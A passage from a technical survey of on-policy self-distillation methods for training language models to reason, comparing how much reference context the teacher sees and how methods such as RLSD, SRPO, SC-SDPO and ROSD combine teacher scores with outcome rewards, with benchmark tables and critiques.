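| Shift, critique by the model itself | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| Correction, full solution | +0.11 | −0.14 | +0.17 |
| Correction, critique by GPT-5.2 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| Correction, critique by the model itself | −0.07 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques using the same reference solution the teacher had. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that to find an error, a model has to search for it, comparing the attempt with the solution until it finds where they conflict. A critic does this search while writing, but a teacher that only scores text never does.

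Finding the error also requires a capable model. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a marked error in 57 to 67 percent of the wrong attempts, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18 to 21 percent of its own. A larger model, Olmo-3-32B-Think, did better as its own critic, with shifts of 0.40 to 0.54. Self-distillation with critiques may therefore become practical for larger models, but a small model still needs an outside critic.

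These critiques quote the sentence containing the error, which Kara and Ersoy found harmful. The two results are compatible because Maniparambil and colleagues measured the text after the error. On the puzzles, when the teacher saw the critique, a self-correction word such as "Wait" or "Actually" was its most likely next token at 23.9 percent of positions after an error, compared with 7.7 percent elsewhere. When it saw the full solution, the figure was 4.9 percent in both places. Quoting the error would therefore probably teach the student to recover from it, while replacing the wrong step would teach the student to avoid it.

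### Hints from a stronger teacher

Yu and colleagues compared more kinds of context using their full method, DOPD, which gives the context to both models. Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B. C-Eval consists of Chinese exam questions in many subjects, and LiveBench covers a mixture of tasks.

| | C-Eval | LiveBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student before training | 60.4 | 35.4 |
| Bare answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
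| No extra context | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Step-wise hints with the working | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Summarized hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| Step-wise hints without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |

On both C-Eval and LiveBench, showing the teacher only the answer worked worse than giving it no context. Hints without the working added 8.3 and 10.4 points respectively, but including the working removed almost all of that benefit. Yu and colleagues conclude that context helps by guiding the student toward a skill, not by containing the correct answer.

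The ranking may not hold outside DOPD. Ordinary distillation with no hints reached 65.2 percent on C-Eval, more than DOPD did with no context, the bare answer or the full working. When Yu and colleagues added hints without the working to ordinary distillation and showed them only to the teacher, the student improved at first and then declined. They designed DOPD around hints of this kind, so its other settings may also work best with them. The table is good evidence about which context to use with DOPD, but weak evidence that replacing OPSD's solution with hints would make OPSD safe.

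### Showing only part of the reasoning

*Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the reference solution the teacher saw. With an exposure of 0.25, the teacher reads the first quarter of the reasoning, then the final answer. With an exposure of 0, it reads only the answer, and an exposure of 1 is ordinary OPSD.

In tests of five fixed exposures on Qwen3-1.7B, the disagreement between teacher and student grew steadily as the teacher saw more of the solution, but accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly changed. Showing half the solution (0.5) scored highest at 57.4 percent, compared with 57.2 for the full solution. The full solution worked best for easy problems, half of it for medium ones, and only the answer for hard ones.

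Their method therefore adjusts the exposure during training. A small network reads six statistics, such as the recent loss and the student's confidence, and outputs a probability distribution over exposures. The program draws one exposure from it and uses it for every problem over several updates. It then rewards the network according to what happens over the next *L* = 20 updates:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\gamma^{\,i-1}\max(0,\ \ell_{i-1}-\ell_{i}) + \lambda\,\bar g$$

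Here ℓᵢ is the distillation loss after update *i*, γ discounts later updates, and ḡ is a weighted average of the log-probability the teacher gives to the reference solution's tokens. The first term rewards exposures that are followed by a falling loss. But it includes only the decreases in loss, so an exposure that only makes the loss fluctuate also gets some reward.

The learned exposure settled between the two extremes. Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, the method beat OPSD by 0.95 points at 1.7B, 2.05 at 4B and 2.33 at 8B. Han and colleagues took the OPSD scores from Zhao and colleagues instead of rerunning it, and both sets of scores use the best checkpoint for each test. Differences between the two groups' setups could account for gains of this size. The evidence from AIME 2024 is also weak, because the learned exposure scored 59.2 percent, less than one problem ahead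 of the full solution. Choosing exposures at random gave 54.9 percent, so varying the exposure isn't enough to help.

### Replacing one correct solution with another

Even when the teacher sees a full solution, its scores depend on which solution it sees. Saadi and Wang (2026), in *One Teacher, Many Views*, measured this on 500 mathematics problems that each had at least two verified solutions. Qwen3-8B wrote one attempt at each problem. At 20 points in each attempt, Saadi and Wang computed the teacher's next-token probabilities once with each solution in the prompt, then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no tokens in common.

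In one example, the teacher was given two correct solutions to the same problem, one at a time, and its five most likely tokens in each case had only one token in common. The student would therefore get quite different training depending on which solution the teacher saw. The example doesn't show how typical such a large change is.

Averaging the teacher's probabilities over several solutions would reduce this dependence and give the student the average teacher, its best target under the forward KL. But most training sets have only one solution per problem, so Saadi and Wang instead make four copies of it, hide a random 30 percent of the tokens in each, and average the teacher's four predictions. This made the teacher less sensitive to the choice of solution on 80.4 percent of the problems. The method doesn't simply make the predictions less certain, since their mean entropy was 0.33 after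 averaging, compared with 0.34 for the originals.

But hiding tokens can't introduce a new method. If the only solution uses factoring, all four copies do too. The teacher may become less sensitive only because it relies less on a solution with missing tokens, and the entropy comparison doesn't rule this out. Comparing the averaged predictions with those of a teacher that sees no solution would help settle this.

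The table gives average avg@12 on the same three competition tests.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPSD | 63.6 | 64.8 | 69.1 | 40.1 |
| Average of four incomplete copies | 64.8 | 66.1 | 69.6 | 41.2 |

The gains are consistent but small, at 0.5 to 1.3 points, and any one of them could be noise. On the DeepSeek model, accuracy stayed between 40.9 and 41.5 percent whether the copies hid 15 or 70 percent of the solution. This and the nearly flat results for fixed exposures suggest that the amount of solution text matters less than its form.

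### Whether the student could work it out

Robert and Qader propose as a general rule that extra context is safe if the student could reconstruct it at test time and harmful if the student has to assume or memorize it. They take the rule from robotics, where a student such as the four-legged robot can use its own sensors to recover the information its teacher has. They rank the bare answer as the riskiest context and the full solution as the next riskiest, and they count plans and feedback on errors among the safer kinds.

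The results for DOPD fit this ranking, since a student can write its own plan before it starts but usually can't know the answer. AR-OPD, a method that Robert and Qader describe, also fits. Its main target comes from a teacher that sees the first half of the reasoning without the answer, and it keeps only 60 percent of the further change caused by showing the teacher the full solution. This reduced shortcuts by more than 20 percent.

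Robert and Qader class the aligned critique as something the student could reconstruct, but Kara and Ersoy instructed their critic to continue the corrected solution through to the final answer, so the critique reveals as much as the full solution does. If it works better, that is probably because it stays close to the student's own text, not because the student could have written it unaided.

The evidence on bare answers is mixed. Han and colleagues found that the full solution worked best on easy problems, as the rule predicts, but the bare answer worked best on hard ones, where the student is least able to find the answer. Kaur and colleagues found that the full solution harmed thinking models more than the bare answer did. Penaloza and colleagues found that the most detailed context usually worked best for OPSD in their tool-use experiments.

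The rule also covers only whether a context does harm, not how much it helps. A context that the student can easily work out is safe but may teach it little. Robert and Qader report such a case, in which the teacher saw a list of criteria for a good answer. The student's answers stayed varied, but accuracy rose only modestly. The most useful context may be one the student can work out but often doesn't. Researchers could test this by measuring how often the student finds the right plan or answer without help, then checking whether training helps most on problems where it sometimes does.

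A stronger teacher changes the comparison because it can teach the student something even without extra context, whereas a self-teacher in the same thinking mode can't, so almost any useful context will look better than none. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, hints that included the working added nothing in DOPD, and the full solution lowered accuracy in the experiments by Kaur and colleagues. The critique kept its advantage over the full solution when Maniparambil and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to score the 1.7B model's attempts. Its signal grew stronger, while the solution's stayed small. It is unknown whether a stronger teacher also changes the order of the bare answer, the full solution and the hints, because Robert and Qader found no study that compares the main kinds of context with a self-teacher on the same models and tests.

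## Combining the teacher's scores with the outcome reward

An outcome reward reliably shows whether an attempt succeeded, but it treats all the attempt's tokens alike. An informed teacher scores tokens individually but often gives the wrong one a higher score. Several methods therefore combine the two, usually on the principle that the outcome should determine whether to reinforce an attempt, and the teacher's scores which tokens to update most. Armandpour and colleagues found that informed teachers pushed in the right direction only slightly more than half the time, which is a good reason to base the direction on the outcome. It is also a reason to doubt that the teacher picks out the right tokens to update most, since that information comes from the same scores.

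### RLSD's update rule

*Self-Distilled RLVR* argues that a student can't match predictions that depend on a reference it can't see, and proposes using those predictions only to set the size of each update. In its method, RLSD, the student makes eight attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and each attempt gets its GRPO advantage *A*. The teacher is a recent copy of the student that also sees the final answer, but not a worked solution. It scores every token in one forward pass.

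If *u* is a token's score, e^*u* is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. RLSD uses this ratio as the token's weight in a successful attempt and turns it upside down in a failed one:

$$w = \begin{cases} e^{u} & \text{if } A > 0 \\ e^{-u} & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

Tokens that the teacher favors therefore get more of the credit for a success and less of the blame for a failure. The token's new advantage is

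$$\hat A = A\,\bigl(1-\lambda+\lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\bigr)$$

where the clip function replaces weights below 0.8 or above 1.2 with those limits. The setting λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 updates. The factor that multiplies *A* is always positive, so the teacher can never turn a reward into a penalty or the reverse.

In the earlier coin problem, four equal bags and 3 loose coins make 31 coins. Two of eight attempts succeed, so the GRPO advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. One failed and one successful attempt are identical until the last number, which is 8 in the failed attempt and 7 in the successful one. The table uses invented probabilities and the initial λ of 0.5. Its OPSD column gives the per-token score.

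| Attempt | Token | Student | Teacher | OPSD | GRPO | RLSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed | "First" | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 | −0.58 | −0.61 |
| Failed | "28" | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| Failed | "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Failed | "8" | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Successful | "First" | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.11 | +1.73 | +1.65 |
| Successful | "28" | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 | +1.73 | +1.91 |
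| Successful | "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.39 | +1.73 | +1.56 |
| Successful | "7" | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.53 | +1.73 | +1.91 |

For the wrong "8", the student's probability is four times the teacher's, so the weight is 4, which is clipped to 1.2. With λ = 0.5, the factor is 1.1, and multiplying −0.58 by it gives −0.64.

RLSD still penalizes the correct "28" in the failed attempt, only slightly less than GRPO does. It penalizes the mistake about 1.2 times as much as the correct step, so it improves credit assignment only modestly. RLSD reinforces "Wait" in the successful attempt, whereas OPSD would lower its probability even there.

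*Self-Distilled RLVR* concludes that the information in the teacher's prompt can't influence the direction of the updates. This is true of each token in each attempt, but not of the total over a group. Suppose all eight attempts contain "28" after the same text. Under GRPO, the two advantages of +1.73 and the six of −0.58 cancel, as they should for a token that made no difference. Under RLSD they become +1.91 and −0.52, which average +0.09, so the student learns to write "28" more often. For "Wait" the average is −0.09. The teacher's preferences therefore still affect the direction of the updates, though much more weakly than in OPSD and only during the first 50 updates.

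The paper also states the objective in a second form, which omits λ and takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products. In a failed attempt, the smaller product is the larger penalty, so this form doesn't limit penalties. A token with a score of −5 would get 148 times GRPO's penalty instead of 1.1 times. The paper's step-by-step algorithm, which the example follows, limits the weight both above and below.

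### RLSD's results

The experiment trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, for 200 updates. The table gives accuracy in percent on five sets of questions about images. MMMU covers college subjects, ZeroBench consists of very hard visual puzzles, and the other three cover mathematics.

| | MMMU | MathVista | MathVision | ZeroBench | WeMath | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
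| Before training | 62.4 | 73.8 | 47.4 | 19.8 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| GRPO | 65.1 | 76.2 | 48.8 | 22.6 | 56.6 | 53.9 |
| OPSD | 63.8 | 75.1 | 47.5 | 21.1 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| SDPO | 65.1 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 25.2 | 52.2 | 52.7 |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added | 63.2 | 75.9 | 48.5 | 22.2 | 54.8 | 52.9 |
| RLSD | 67.2 | 78.1 | 52.7 | 24.9 | 58.0 | 56.2 |

RLSD finished 4.69 points above the starting model and 2.32 above GRPO, and it beat GRPO on all five tests. It also beat a GRPO run with 400 updates. Adding the OPSD loss to GRPO's did worse than GRPO alone, which supports giving the two signals separate roles. According to the paper, this is because the distillation loss has no upper limit and can overwhelm the reward. Adding the two signals isn't always harmful, though, since OPSD with an outcome reward beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the tool-use experiments by Penaloza and colleagues.

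The size of RLSD's lead is puzzling. Once λ reaches zero, after 50 of the 200 updates, RLSD is the same as GRPO. Before that, the teacher can change a token's advantage by at most 10 percent, and only 3 to 6 percent of the weights reach the limits. If the teacher's scores produced the lead, they did so through small changes early in training. This is possible because early updates affect what the student tries later, and RLSD's entropy stayed higher than GRPO's. But the lead could also be due to chance, and the table has no repeated runs. The longer GRPO run doesn't rule out chance, since a run whose entropy has collapsed may gain little from more updates.

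Related methods differ in how much influence they give the teacher. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) adds a multiple of the per-token score to the GRPO advantage instead of multiplying the two, so a strongly negative score can turn reinforcement into a penalty. *VASPO* (2026) uses a second network to estimate an advantage for each token, as in PPO, and lets the teacher adjust only the positive advantages. *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026) reduces the teacher's influence at positions where its predictions are uncertain.

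### Sending only the failed attempts to the teacher

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, choose an update for each attempt instead of each token. Their method, SRPO, applies the SDPO update to failed attempts for which the teacher has extra context, and the GRPO update to successful attempts and the remaining failed ones. SRPO gives less weight to positions where the teacher's entropy is high, so a position with an entropy of 2 nats counts about a seventh as much as one with zero entropy.

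SRPO assumes that a successful attempt needs no correction, and that a failed one has a local error the teacher can address. Li, Yang and colleagues argue that training one successful attempt toward another imposes arbitrary preferences between equally good solutions. Their test on chemistry questions supports this. SDPO kept most of its benefit when trained only on failed attempts, but using only successful ones lowered accuracy and made training unstable.

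They used the science and tool-use tasks from the original SDPO experiments. For each training time, the table gives the highest avg@16 reached on each task within that time, averaged over the five tasks.

| | 1 hour | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 61.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, SDPO | 64.8 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SRPO | 66.9 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 61.8 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
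| Qwen3-4B, SDPO | 65.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, SRPO | 65.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 |

SDPO led GRPO after one hour but then plateaued, while SRPO learned quickly and kept improving. SRPO gradually turns into GRPO as more of the student's attempts succeed. RLSD makes a similar transition on a fixed schedule.

Another group, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), reran the comparison in *Restoring the Sweet Spot* and found almost no advantage for SRPO. After 200 updates, Qwen3-8B scored 71.8 percent with SRPO and 71.6 percent with SDPO, and SRPO's gradients were unstable. The rerun used the same learning rate for both methods, which is twice what Li, Yang and colleagues used for SRPO, so it may understate what SRPO can do. It does show that SRPO's gain depends on the settings.

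### Favoring problems of middling difficulty

Liu, Cao and colleagues use the outcomes only to decide how much each problem should count. If a share *p* of the *G* attempts at a problem succeeds, the absolute values of GRPO's advantages add up to

$$2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

With two successes in eight, this is 6.9. It is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. SDPO's scores don't vary this way, so easy and impossible problems get about as much weight as those the student is just learning to solve. The proposed method, SC-SDPO, multiplies each problem's SDPO loss by √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the problems with mixed results.

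SC-SDPO raised the average from 71.6 to 74.8 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 68.3 to 70.1 percent for OLMo-3-7B. The largest gains were 5.8 points in physics and 5.0 in biology, but those test sets have only 80 and 50 questions, so each gain amounts to fewer than five questions. Without the square root in the weight, the Qwen average was 71.3 percent, and training only on problems with success rates between 20 and 80 percent gave 70.7 percent, both slightly below unweighted SDPO. This sensitivity to the form of the weight could reflect the theory behind the square root or just noise.

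The method assumes that the teacher's scores point in the right direction and changes only the relative weight of each problem. A biased score therefore stays biased, and it may get more weight than before on problems with mixed results.

### Following the teacher less where it disagrees more

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, change the distribution that the student has to match. At each position, the target for token *v* is proportional to

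$$p_t(v)^{1-\alpha}\,p_s(v)^{\alpha}$$

where α rises with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between teacher and student, up to a fixed maximum. In the three-token example, the student's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the teacher's were 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. With α at 0.5, the target is about 0.38, 0.51 and 0.11, so the student still moves toward token B but not as far.

With a reverse-KL loss and the student's current probabilities in the target, this multiplies the ordinary update at that position by 1 − α without changing its direction. DemoPSD thus relies on the assumption that a large disagreement usually comes from the teacher's extra information rather than a mistake by the student. When the student has made a mistake, the correction is weaker. Armandpour and colleagues found that the size of the disagreement hardly predicts whether the teacher's signal helps, so there is little independent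 support for either explanation of large disagreements.

Li, Shi and colleagues report up to 4.2 percent higher accuracy than the earlier methods on science questions in four subjects, and 35 to 97 percent more entropy during training than SDPO. Accuracy on GPQA, which they did not train on, held steady, while SDPO's gradually declined. Smaller updates should preserve entropy and unrelated skills regardless of why they are smaller, so running SDPO with a lower learning rate would be a useful comparison.

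### Starting at the first wrong sentence

In *Beyond Imitation*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to find the error explicitly. They first measured how SDPO's signal is distributed across failed attempts at science questions. In all three subjects, the average divergence was larger in the valid text before the first error than in the sentence containing that error.

Reflective On-policy Self-Distillation (ROSD) keeps only problems with both successful and failed attempts. The model compares each failed attempt with the shortest successful one, writes a short idea for correcting it, and quotes the first wrong sentence. The teacher then scores the failed attempt with this idea in its prompt instead of the full solution. The loss covers only the text from the quoted sentence onward, or the whole attempt if the program can't find the quotation in it. For a successful attempt, the model summarizes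 the main idea and the loss covers every token.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues tested each of the two changes without the other. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the same five tasks.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 72.0 | 52.7 |
| SDPO | 67.0 | 72.5 | 50.3 |
| Loss starts at the error, teacher sees the solution | 67.6 | 70.5 | 51.0 |
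| Loss covers everything, teacher sees the idea | 69.7 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| ROSD | 72.8 | 73.5 | 53.4 |

Starting the loss at the error did little by itself and lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 2 points compared with SDPO. It helped only when the teacher was also given the corrective idea. This agrees with the experiments on aligned critiques, where what the teacher was given to read mattered more than having a correct solution. ROSD beat the better of GRPO and SDPO by about 3 points for the 4B model, but by only about 1 point for the 8B model and 0.7 for Llama, which could be noise.

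ROSD assumes that the model can find its own mistakes. Maniparambil and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B located errors in its own attempts only about a fifth of the time, so the method probably needs a larger model or an outside critic. A misplaced quotation makes the loss skip the real error or cover valid steps.

The three groups that tested SRPO, SC-SDPO and ROSD used the same five tasks, but their average scores for GRPO with Qwen3-8B ranged from 65.8 to 74.0 percent. Differences in setup therefore change scores by more than most of the methods' gains, so comparing scores from different papers won't show which method is best.

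### Problems that remain

When every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO's advantage is zero, and it stays zero when RLSD multiplies it by the teacher's weight. SC-SDPO gives the problem zero weight, and ROSD leaves it out. SRPO can still learn from it if the environment returns an error message, but its main experiments used only successful attempts as context. These methods mostly lose the ability to learn from unsolved problems, which was one of the main arguments for OPSD. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) treats these problems separately and encourages the student to explore, but that doesn't tell the student what was wrong with its attempts.

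An attempt can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. On a four-option science question, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. GRPO reinforces every step of such an attempt, and so does SRPO, because it sends successful attempts to GRPO. RLSD can reduce the reinforcement of a bad step by at most 10 percent. In the table of four tokens, a bad step with the same probabilities as "Wait" would still get +1.56 in a successful attempt. OPSD could lower the probability of such a step because it ignores the outcome. RLSD cannot, because the rule that protects it from a misleading teacher also applies when the teacher correctly scores a step as bad.

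The teacher's ratio can still reflect style. In the failed attempt, "Wait" and the wrong "8" have the same ratio and get the same penalty, although only the "8" is a mistake. The outcome reward doesn't distinguish between them because both are in the same attempt.

### Whether the teacher's knowledge matters

If RLSD works because the teacher sees the answer, replacing the teacher's per-token weights with uninformative ones should remove the gain. RLSD's main experiments don't include this test. Random weights with an average of 1, drawn independently of the text, would leave GRPO's expected update unchanged and only add noise. Weights based on the student's uncertainty would be a harder test, because they may help even without the answer. *STARE* (2026) adjusts GRPO's advantages this way, using how improbable each token was under the student, with no informed teacher.

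The closest published evidence is in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026). He, Wu and Wang scored each of 400 attempts at mathematics problems under two opposite prompts. One told the model that the attempt was correct and praised its reasoning extravagantly, and the other told it that the attempt was wrong and condemned it. Under GRPO, opposite verdicts would produce opposite updates. But among the tokens whose log-probability changed noticeably under both prompts, 91 to 96 percent changed in the same direction. The large changes were mostly on words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while digits and mathematical operators hardly changed.

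Neither prompt contains any information about where an error might be, so the teacher had little chance of locating one. However, He and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with correct and incorrect reference solutions. The full-vocabulary signal may still contain some useful information, since about 42 percent of it differed between the two verdicts. Subtracting the 58 percent they had in common might leave a better signal, much as Shen and colleagues subtract the effect of an unrelated problem.

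He and colleagues instead reduce the advantage of tokens that are sensitive to either prompt, then rescale the others to keep the total the same. As in RLSD, the outcome determines the advantage's sign. This method beat GRPO in mathematics with the same number of updates, but training became unstable when the sensitive tokens' share was reduced too much. *Learning from Own Solutions* does nearly the opposite, giving most weight to the quarter of tokens where teacher and student differ most. Its student kept more entropy than one trained with DAPO. The reversed update, which pushes the student away from the teacher, also beat GRPO.

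Such different uses of the same scores seem unlikely to all work by locating mistakes. Some of the gains may come simply from treating tokens unequally, or from slowing the loss of entropy. Running RLSD with a teacher that sees the answer to a different problem would test this, because the token weights would be computed in the same way but without the relevant answer.
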